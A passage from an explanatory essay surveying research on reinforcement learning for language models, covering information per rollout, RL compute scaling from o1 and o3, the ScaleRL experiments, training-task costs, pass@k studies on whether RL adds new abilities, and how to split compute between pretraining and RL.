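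Earlier work had already suggested that RL needs little capacity. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared full training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + γBA

Low-rank adapters train thin matrices added to a model instead of all its parameters, and the rank is the width of those matrices. At rank 1, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million trainable parameters. In RL on mathematics, this reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion. In supervised training on larger datasets, low-rank adapters did worse than full training once the data exceeded their capacity.

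Thinking Machines had expected this result because the rewards in its experiment carried few bits of information relative to the adapter's size. The experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, and the smallest adapter had almost ten times that many parameters. The company predicts that LoRA could also reproduce R1-Zero.

The article also derives the one-bit limit, and the derivation shows what exactly is limited. For one rollout, the policy-gradient update is

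G = ∇ log p(rollout) × advantage

The first factor, a direction in a space of billions of parameters, depends only on the model and the answer it sampled. The reward enters only through the advantage, so the update cannot contain more information about the reward than the advantage does. A single bit of reward can therefore reinforce a solution thousands of tokens long, if the model was able to produce it.

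RL also trains the model on its own mistakes. A textbook may explain how to solve a problem, but according to the Dwarkesh Podcast post, it contains no reasoning trace that would teach this particular model to notice and fix its errors. In RL, the model makes those errors during training and is rewarded for the rollouts in which it recovers.

Feedback can also carry more than one bit. Ord considers partial credit, where a 32-bit score would raise the theoretical ceiling to 32 bits per rollout, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Thinking Machines notes that the limit on bits per rollout may apply only to policy-gradient methods. When an agent's program fails a test, the error message contains far more than one bit, but a plain policy gradient doesn't train the model to predict that message. A model trained with an algorithm that did could learn more from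 each attempt. Distillation of the kind DeepSeek used for V4 gives a target at every token of the model's own answers, but it requires training the teacher models first.

Denser feedback takes extra compute to produce. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic or Not to Critic*, compared PPO, whose second network estimates the expected reward, with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs. At small compute budgets, the second network could save enough rollouts to offset the compute it used. At large budgets, GRPO could match PPO with less training compute.

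### The o1 and o3 training curves

Performance curves avoid the problem of deciding what a bit is worth. In October 2025, Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, compared the two charts from o1's launch. One shows accuracy against RL compute, the other against inference compute, meaning the compute the finished model uses to answer. He read a third curve from the launch of o3, which used another version of the AIME test:

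| Chart | What increased | Increase | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Inference compute | 100 times | about 20% to 80% |
| o1 | RL compute | 100 times | about 33% to 66% |
| o1 and o3 | RL compute | 10,000 times | about 26% to 88% |

From these he concludes that going from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times more inference or 10,000 times more RL compute. The RL figure is rounded up, since the slopes in the table imply about 4,300 times more RL compute on the o1 curve and 7,400 times more on the combined one. On either curve, RL needs nearly twice as many tenfold increases as inference.

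Ord finds the same relationship between RL compute and tokens used in charts that compare whole models. o3 had about ten times o1's RL compute and matched its scores with about a third of the tokens. On two other benchmarks, GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but OpenAI has not published GPT-5's figure, so the second comparison is only weak evidence for the relationship.

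A constant shortage of bits would not produce the shallow slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as some other method for the same gain, its curve on a logarithmic axis would move to the right and keep its slope. Rollouts that get longer during training could flatten the curve. If rollout length rises in proportion to the number of rollouts so far, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times as much compute produces only ten times as many rollouts. R1-Zero's answers lengthened greatly during training. If o1's did too, part of the apparent inefficiency came from the compute used to teach the model to reason for longer.

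It is hard to separate the gains from RL from the gains from extra inference compute. Ord compares two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and the reasoning model Sonnet 3.7, which was probably built on it. At equal answer length, the reasoning model was only somewhat better. Most of its advantage came from using about 30 times as many tokens. Ord infers that RL's main contribution was to make long reasoning useful. He stresses that while RL might have added 1% to the training cost, the developer pays for the longer answers every time somebody uses the model.

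There is no unique way to split that gain, because Sonnet 3.6 could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, and Sonnet 3.7 would have gained little from its training if held to short answers. More RL may also raise the level at which extra inference stops helping, which a comparison at middling scores would miss. Epoch AI accepts much of Ord's analysis but expects the burden to be less lasting than he does, since the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. It also says there is little data on RL scaling, and thinks RL has probably become much more compute-efficient since o1 and o3.

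### The end of nearly free growth

Early RL was a bargain despite the poor slope, because it started so small. If pretraining costs one unit, a tenfold increase in RL has these effects on the total:

| RL before | RL after | Total before | Total after | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

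The third row starts with equal compute for RL and pretraining, a point Grok 4 had apparently reached by July 2025. How much further RL scaling multiplies total compute depends on whether compute is measured in chip-time or FLOP. If Grok 4's RL matched its pretraining in chip-time but used only 0.3 times as many FLOP, as in the earlier example, another tenfold increase in RL compute would multiply total FLOP by about three.

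Ord expected OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to reach parity soon. He allowed for one more jump in reasoning from a further tenfold increase, but wrote, "I think that is the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling." A month later, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he softened this to "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL. Both versions also describe RL training as nearing its effective limit, a much stronger claim than that it will stop being cheap.

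His most dramatic figure is that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, for which OpenAI used about 100 times more pretraining. Older studies, one of them on board games, suggest that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more inference. His own rule is that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, which turns 1,000 into a million. If he had used the slope he read from the o1 curve instead of rounding it, the result would have been about 280,000. That increase would still be unaffordable, but the estimate is too sensitive to small errors to set a limit on RL.

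Developments in 2026 fit the claim about compute requirements better than the claim about a limit. Cursor kept scaling its own training past parity, and the total training compute behind its models rose by two-thirds from Composer 2 to Composer 2.5. After Composer 2.5, a further tenfold increase in Cursor's own training compute would multiply the total by almost nine.

Benchmark data, however, show no sign that the gains ran out on the schedule Ord's wording implied. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist examined Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and then stayed about constant. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that speed up AI research,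 but nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic instead benefited from large-scale RL later than OpenAI did. The data are sparse, and neither explanation separates the effect of RL compute from that of better methods or longer inference.

By September 2026 researchers were discussing why RL had worked better than expected. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) interviewed John Schulman of Thinking Machines, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten. According to 张's Chinese account of the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), Millidge attributed much of RL's success to midtraining. He said that large amounts of synthetic reasoning data bring a model about 80% of the way to its final state before RL begins. He also argued that RL's single bit is clean, whereas SFT buries the useful signal in noise. Morris and colleagues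 give a similar explanation.

Ord also predicted in his first essay that RL would give models deep ability in the areas developers train them on, but fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with each larger pretraining run. Millidge told Patel that RL already generalizes to some degree in practice, but he gave no measurements, so Ord's prediction remains open.

### The ScaleRL experiments

OpenAI's curves come from one company and have few details attached. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran a controlled study instead, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of the runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of about 53,000 maths problems. The researchers held back 1,000 of these and measured the model's pass rate on them every 100 steps. They then fitted an S-shaped curve:

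R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute so far, R(C) is the pass rate and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. C_mid and B describe efficiency. With B = 2, close to the value for the study's best recipe, tripling compute from C_mid takes the model from 50% of its possible gain to 90%, and tripling it again takes the model to 99%.

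The researchers first changed a baseline similar to GRPO one element at a time:

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the final layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different loss (CISPO or GSPO) | Much higher ceiling |
| Leaving out groups whose rewards are all equal | Higher ceiling |
| Retiring problems once the model solves 90% of attempts | Higher ceiling |
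| Generating rollouts continuously while updating the model | Much better efficiency, similar ceiling |
| Different ways of normalizing advantages | Little difference |

Precision has a surprisingly large effect. The chips that generate rollouts and the chips that update the model run different software and compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so small differences distort the update. The two changes to the choice of problems follow directly from the bit count.

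Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reverted one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these runs ended near the same ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. For example, going back to the older loss lowered B, which measures efficiency, from 2.01 to 1.77. The large effects in the first round therefore depended partly on weaknesses elsewhere in the baseline. Higher precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place, but it still helped a larger one.

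Increasing scale raised final performance more reliably. Raising the maximum generation length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a higher final pass rate, as did using larger batches. The method that performs best in a short run can therefore easily do worse than others in a long one. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute.

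The fitted curves forecast later performance well. In the largest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the model's performance followed it closely up to 100,000. For Scout, a fit to 16,000 hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Based on three repeat runs, the margin of error on the ceiling was about ±0.02. However, these forecasts extrapolate by a factor of only two or three, while Ord's argument concerns factors of ten to a million. The curve also predicts performance on held-back problems from the same dataset, and with small batches, scores on other benchmarks stalled while the pass rate on those problems was still improving.

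The study supports Epoch AI's point that efficiency depends heavily on the training recipe, so slopes from 2024 and early 2025 are a poor guide to later models. It also shows that gains level off for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, which Ord's straight lines don't capture. Additional compute in these runs meant going through the same problems again.

### Tasks and rollout length

A model therefore needs new problems of suitable difficulty to keep learning. For agents, each problem also needs an environment (the software in which the model acts) and a reliable way to check the result. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (2026) notes that benchmarks for agents typically contain a few dozen to a few hundred handwritten tasks, which is enough to test a model but far too few to train one. Epoch AI calls creating tasks a key bottleneck and warns that developers risk wasting much of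 their additional RL compute if they lack varied, high-quality tasks.

Developers have responded by buying tasks. SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 companies that sell RL environments. Agents practise tasks such as ordering food on copies of websites, which often cost about $20,000 each. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies, which implies a total cost of several million dollars. Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, according to a report in The Information cited by Epoch AI.

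Good tasks are more valuable when each attempt is long. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025) assumes 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens. At those rates, one task uses $480 of compute in a single training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses it in five runs. Mechanize sells RL tasks, so it has an interest in a high figure, and it attributes the 64 attempts to R1, which used 16. With 16 attempts, the amounts fall to $120 and $600. Even so, a developer would save little by buying a badly made task for a few dollars. Each attempt costs $7.50 and gives the model at most one bit of information if the reward is pass or fail.

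Rollout length also limits how fast training can go, whatever the budget. A run with as many updates as R1-Zero's would last about 22 months if each update had to wait for a fresh set of 93-minute rollouts (the software-engineering median in the Microsoft AI chart). ScaleRL lets training run up to eight updates ahead of the rollouts, which could cut this to roughly 12 weeks. Larger batches and fewer updates would also help, but more chips alone would not, because a model writes each rollout one token at a time.

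Models may not need to train on reasoning as long as they will later use. Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 benefited from longer reasoning only up to about the length they had seen in training, but that some recent models keep improving far beyond it. He calls this ability compute extrapolation. For example, a model trained on rollouts of up to 100,000 tokens might make good use of a million. Developers would then get some of the benefit of very long rollouts without training on them, and the fall in bits per token would matter less than Ord feared. Tillman thinks labs began to master this only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to work best where a model can easily recognize partial progress, as in mathematics and cybersecurity.

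## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or draw out those pretraining supplied?

One view is that RL only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce after pretraining. If so, pretraining still limits what a model can do, however large RL's share of compute becomes. The opposing view is that RL can teach a model new procedures. R1-Zero's rise on AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% fits both views, because an average score doesn't show whether the base model could have solved the same problems with more attempts.

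### Counting solvable problems

The usual test gives both models many attempts at each problem. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem once in 100 tries on average, its pass@1 on that problem is 1% and its pass@100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Pass@100 is below 100% because successes fall at random, so some sets of 100 attempts contain two or more and others contain none.

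For a single problem, the model with the higher pass@1 also has the higher pass@k. Over a whole benchmark the order can reverse. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves each in 5% of attempts, while the RL-trained model solves one in 90% of attempts and never solves the other:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 99.4% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% |

In this example RL makes the model nine times as accurate on average, but puts one of the two problems out of reach.

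### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics they mainly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plus an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

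The team also ran RL itself, training the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and testing it on 821 others from the same collection:

| RL steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
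| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the new problems, pass@1 nearly tripled, while pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems, mostly late in the run. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, so some of the algorithms left the number of solvable problems almost unchanged.

Lists of the solved problems show the same pattern. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL-trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the model after RL failed to solve four that it could solve before RL, and solved one that it previously could not. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) also report that, across the benchmarks they tested, more problems lost a verified solution after RL than gained one.

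Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the RL-trained model's answers were under the base model. These answers were about as probable as those the base model tends to write, which suggests that RL had not introduced a new way of reasoning. However, the comparison covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model.

Distillation had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's solutions beat its own base model at every k, and the team concludes that a model can learn new reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher. But R1 had already gone through a great deal of RL. The result shows that R1 could do things the small Qwen model couldn't, but leaves open whether R1 had abilities its own base model lacked.

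### Problems the base model never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for problems that the starting model always failed. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a text-based programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so neither could have appeared in any model's training text. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given colour sequence. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each (0% at pass@128).

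Ordinary RL made no progress, since every attempt scored zero. The team therefore trained in two phases:

1. The reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. This gave the model something to learn from, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, and almost no program passed every test.
2. The reward then went only to programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%.

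Researchers call such a jump after a long plateau "grokking". The two-phase method failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where the model never wrote a fully correct program. Practice on related puzzles could replace the first phase only if they resembled the target. Puzzles about matching colour patterns helped, but puzzles of similar difficulty that treated colours as binary digits did not.

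Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model first practiced skills separately, such as simulating a moving container or added gravity. For some pairs of skills, it then solved 60–70% of problems that combined both, compared with almost none before RL. It still failed nearly every problem that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make the ball repeat its path exactly.

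Nvidia's ProRL study (2025) tested whether longer RL helps. According to Sun and colleagues, the longer training extended what the model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, namely a type of two-dimensional letter puzzle. They caution that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to identify what the model newly learned through RL and why.

A much shorter run can have a similar effect. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model for 200 steps on mathematics alone. On BoxNet, a task from the same puzzle collection that ProRL used, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. However, their most common result, especially in mathematics, was higher pass@1 and lower pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues describe. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the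 training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a programming benchmark.

### Combining skills

A model could also gain an ability by combining skills it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 25 functions that transform strings of text, such as one that removes repeated adjacent letters. The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", so a model could not guess what they did.

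An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first learned each function separately, by fine-tuning on its own correct answers. The team then trained copies of it in different ways, using only some of the functions, and tested them on nested combinations of the others:

| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two nested functions | Accuracy on three |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
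| Fine-tuning on correct answers to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Fine-tuning is next-token prediction, so the last two rows compare that objective with RL on the same problems. The model trained with RL on pairs also solved about 15% of problems with four nested functions, although it had never been trained on more than two.

Extra attempts closed the gap between the models before and after RL on the easy problems, as in the results of Yue and colleagues, but widened it on the hard ones. On problems with five nested functions, a model trained with RL on single functions and pairs led by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such gains because they tested RL on problems that base models could already solve.

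The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. RL on string functions raised accuracy on three-number problems from about 17% to 35%, but a model that had not already learned the basic version of the game failed completely.

The experiment may overstate how much new ability RL added. Llama could probably follow nested functions to some extent before the experiment, and fine-tuning on about 116,000 answers to single-function problems may have taught it to ignore the nesting. More than half of the fine-tuned model's responses to three-function problems ignored it. RL on two-function problems might then have partly corrected a habit that fine-tuning created.

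Results from other experiments differ on what a model needs before RL can teach it to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate maths skills made models good at each one but rarely helped with problems that combined two. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of combined problems in the training set. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that including combined problems was not enough. RL extended a model's ability from two-part problems to those with three to five parts, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model had the individual skills.

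The method also works on ordinary maths problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to one became an input to the other. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 74% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 46% after RL on the separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%.

Some combinations are harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked the structure of a model's Countdown solutions during RL. The model first mastered solutions that split the problem evenly into two smaller calculations. It learned long chains later, and one lopsided form remained unreliable.

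### Guesses, sample sizes and short runs

A model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer to any given problem. Lucky guessing probably helps base models more than models trained with reinforcement learning, because base models' answers vary more.

Yue and colleagues took several precautions against counting lucky guesses as solved problems. For each model, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its problems, and the RL-trained model for 23. They also removed AIME problems that a model could guess without reasoning, which left 18 of 30, and the base model still overtook the RL-trained one. Programming problems are hard to guess because a program must pass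 every test.

However, judging the reasoning is not always simple. In one base-model solution that the paper prints as correct, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the two errors cancel and it reaches the right answer, 73.

The choice of k is a problem for both sides. With enough attempts, any model that gives every token some probability will eventually write a correct solution, so no value of k marks a true limit. A score of zero also doesn't prove that a model can't solve the problems. If Sun and colleagues gave the model 128 attempts at each of their 100 test problems, a model with an average success rate of one in 5,000 would still have scored zero about 8% of the time. The model made about 346,000 attempts during the 450-step plateau, enough to find solutions that the initial test would probably miss.

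Small samples can likewise make an old method look new. Cheng and colleagues compared the methods their Qwen model used in 16 answers per question before RL and 16 after. RL reduced the average number of distinct methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers. For one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of occurrences, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used binary search, which is faster. But a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

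A high pass@k is useful only when something can pick out the correct attempt. Unit tests do this for code and proof checkers for formal mathematics, so generating 256 attempts can be practical for such problems. Someone who asks an ordinary maths question and has no answer key gains little from one correct answer among 256.

The length and variety of training also affect the comparison. In the 450-step run above, each step used 128 problems from a set of 2,000, so the model trained on each problem about 29 times. Some of the fall in pass@256 may come from that repetition. In a separate test, increasing the attempts per training problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@128, though the base model still scored higher at large k. More steps on the same problems would probably not have helped, since pass@256 kept falling as training continued.

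### A study with known pretraining data

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what data Qwen or Llama models were pretrained on, so it is hard to tell what RL added. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. (Yue here is Xiang Yue, not the Yang Yue who led the pass@k study.)

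The models had 100 million parameters and learned from artificial word problems, for example about the numbers of animals in different zoos. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty. Pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The team then ran RL on problems of various difficulties and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses:

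| Operations in the test problem | Base model at pass@128 | Effect of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Close to the maximum | Higher pass@1, no gain in pass@128 |
| 11–14 | Some success | Higher pass@128 after RL on problems with 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 | Almost no success | Higher pass@128 after RL on problems with 11–14 operations |

The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 points. RL extended the model's abilities when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were at the edge of its competence, where it usually failed but sometimes succeeded. Much easier or harder problems worked less well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this explains the disagreement between earlier studies, because those that found no new abilities mostly tested familiar maths and programming, while those that found them used unfamiliar tasks. The first row is weaker evidence than the others because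 a model near the maximum score has almost no room to improve.

Another experiment varied how much pretraining covered a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. The pretraining examples in that setting all had only two operations. When they made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL could not teach the model to solve problems in that setting. With 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points. But 1% of this small corpus is about 100 million tokens, so the threshold for a corpus of trillions of tokens could be a much smaller percentage.

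The team also divided a fixed amount of compute between midtraining and RL, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Using 20% for RL gave the best pass@1 on problems in that range, while using 80% worked better on harder problems. Midtraining followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Continued next-token prediction therefore seems to prepare a model for RL, even when both stages cover the same type of problem. All these results come from very small models and one narrow kind of arithmetic.

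### Why RL can be faster than prediction alone

RL can produce a large gain even when the pretraining data already contain the right method. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) explains how, using a task called parity, in which the model receives a row of bits and must output whether the number of ones is odd or even.

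The training text contains short examples, which give the answer immediately, and long examples, which work through the bits one by one and write down the parity so far, so each step is easy. Learning to give the answer directly is very hard, and researchers believe the number of examples a network needs grows exponentially with the number of bits.

Let p be the fraction of long examples. In pretraining, the model soon learns the long method and uses it in a fraction p of its answers, all of them correct. Otherwise it writes a short answer, which is no better than a coin toss. Its accuracy when it samples answers at random is therefore

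p + (1 − p)/2

If a fraction p = 0.25 of the training examples are long, a model that samples its tokens answers correctly 62.5% of the time. A model that always writes its most probable next token does worse. Its first token is the parity of the first bit, which matches all the long examples and, by chance, half of the short ones. Of all the examples, a fraction p match and continue, while (1 − p)/2 match and stop. Stopping is more probable whenever p is below 1/3, so the model stops and gives an effectively random answer. Tsilivis and colleagues found this threshold in experiments and proved it for a simplified model. With 50 bits and p = 0.25, a model choosing the most probable token was still only about 50% accurate after almost 13 million training sequences.

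The simplest form of RL keeps the model's correct answers and trains on them. All the long answers survive, but only half of the short ones do, so each round doubles the ratio of long answers to short ones:

p/(1 − p) → 2p/(1 − p)

If p starts at 0.25, one round changes the ratio from 1:3 to 2:3. Long answers then make up 40% of the total, which is above the threshold. If p starts at 0.01, crossing the threshold takes six rounds. This also explains how answers can get longer during RL without any reward for length, as R1-Zero's did.

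In the experiments, RL raised accuracy to 100% after a tiny number of examples compared with pretraining. RL could fail if it began before the model had learned the long method well enough. With only 11 or 12 bits, next-token prediction alone eventually solved the task.

RL adds no new method here, since the pretraining data already contains correct solutions. But it turns a model with no apparent ability to compute parity into one that is always right, which next-token prediction alone could not do with any reasonable amount of data. The theory assumes that the pretraining data contains correct demonstrations, so it can't explain how Sun and colleagues' model learned to write Manufactoria programs.

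### How far RL moves a model

If RL only brings out existing abilities, one might expect it to change the model little. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured the change with KL divergence and found that, of the many ways to solve a new task, RL tends towards those closest to the original model, while SFT can end up much further away. They argue that this is why RL preserves more of the model's earlier abilities. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in their experiments.

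*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports smaller KL divergence and less forgetting with RL than with SFT, but found a weaker link between the two. The correlation was only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, so KL divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% in the other study. The two studies measured KL divergence on different data, which may explain part of the difference. RL does not prevent forgetting altogether, since the models of Cheng and colleagues got worse at some tasks outside mathematics.

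A small KL divergence also fits either side of the dispute. Suppose RL raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 90%. The smallest possible KL divergence between the new and old distributions over complete answers is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.99) ≈ 3.8

If the original success rate was one in a million, the minimum rises only to about 12.1, or about 0.001 per token over a 10,000-token rollout. RL can therefore make a model reliably find a solution that the base model would practically never find, while keeping it close to the base model.

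RL also makes limited changes to the network's parameters. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined ten models and seven RL algorithms and found that RL changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters and left the rest practically the same. Runs with different random seeds, data or algorithms changed many of the same parameters, more than chance would explain.

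These changes were spread across nearly all parts of the network, and the update to almost every weight matrix was nearly full-rank, so a low-rank adapter could not reproduce it exactly. Yet Thinking Machines matched full-parameter RL on mathematics with rank-1 adapters, so the gain does not seem to require such complex updates. In a 7-billion-parameter model, 5% to 30% of the parameters is still 350 million to 2.1 billion, more than enough to store a new procedure.

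### Do the results apply to frontier systems?

Most of these experiments used models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the controlled study used far smaller ones. Frontier systems have since proved open mathematical conjectures. Their pretraining data cannot have contained those proofs, so the systems did more than recall a solution. But a new proof can consist of familiar steps in a new order, and a base model might in principle produce each step. It is also unclear how much RL contributed to these proofs, because larger pretraining runs, long inference and teams of agents may all have helped.

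The distinction between sharpening and discovery becomes less useful as tasks get longer. Suppose a proof or program needs 100 consecutive steps, and the model can't recover from a mistake. If the base model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model succeeds 37% of the time. Every step was already within the base model's ability, yet in a test with 1,024 attempts, it would almost certainly appear that only the RL-trained model can do the task.

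Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale RL, and training in which a model acts repeatedly and responds to feedback, might overcome the limit they found. Developers now do both, so results from small models that answered maths problems in one go probably understate what current RL adds. Prior knowledge seems more likely to remain important at scale, because RL has nothing to reinforce unless the model occasionally succeeds or earns partial credit.

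No public study appears to compare a leading frontier system with its own base model at large k. DeepSeek has released both R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, and its base model, so researchers could run this comparison on them. The results would show whether RL narrows the range of problems a 671-billion-parameter model can solve, as it often did for 7-billion-parameter models.

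## How should a fixed budget be divided between pretraining and reinforcement learning?

Extra compute should go into a stronger base model if RL mostly helps a model find solutions it could already produce, but more of the budget should go to RL if it can teach new procedures. Experiments so far give some support to both views, so the best split depends on how quickly the returns to each stage diminish. Few studies have varied both stages together, and those studies used small models.

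### Learning from experience

The best-known case for RL is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard RL textbook. They predict that the data AI systems generate by acting will eventually dwarf the human data they learn from. They argue that developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model, and that human data cannot contain discoveries nobody has made yet. An agent's own experience has no such limit, and it becomes more demanding as the agent improves. They also want rewards to come from measured results, such as exam scores or the strength of a new material, because a human judge who rates ideas in advance may reject one that would have worked.

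Their precedent is AlphaZero. AlphaGo, the earlier Go program, began by imitating human games and then improved through RL. AlphaZero started from random play and learned only from games against itself. It became stronger than AlphaGo and found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

Board games suit this method unusually well. The rules limit a player to a short list of legal moves (20 at the start of a chess game), and every game ends in a result. Even two players choosing moves at random sometimes reach checkmate, so there is something to learn from the start. Because the opponent is always equally strong, each side wins about half of the decisive games, and a win-or-lose reward carries the most information when wins and losses are equally likely.

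A language model with random parameters has no such luck. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of guessing a particular four-token answer is one in 10²⁰. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, describe the general problem with a simple formula. If a task takes T decisions, each correct with probability P, and the reward requires all of them to be right, the reward arrives with probability

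Pᵀ

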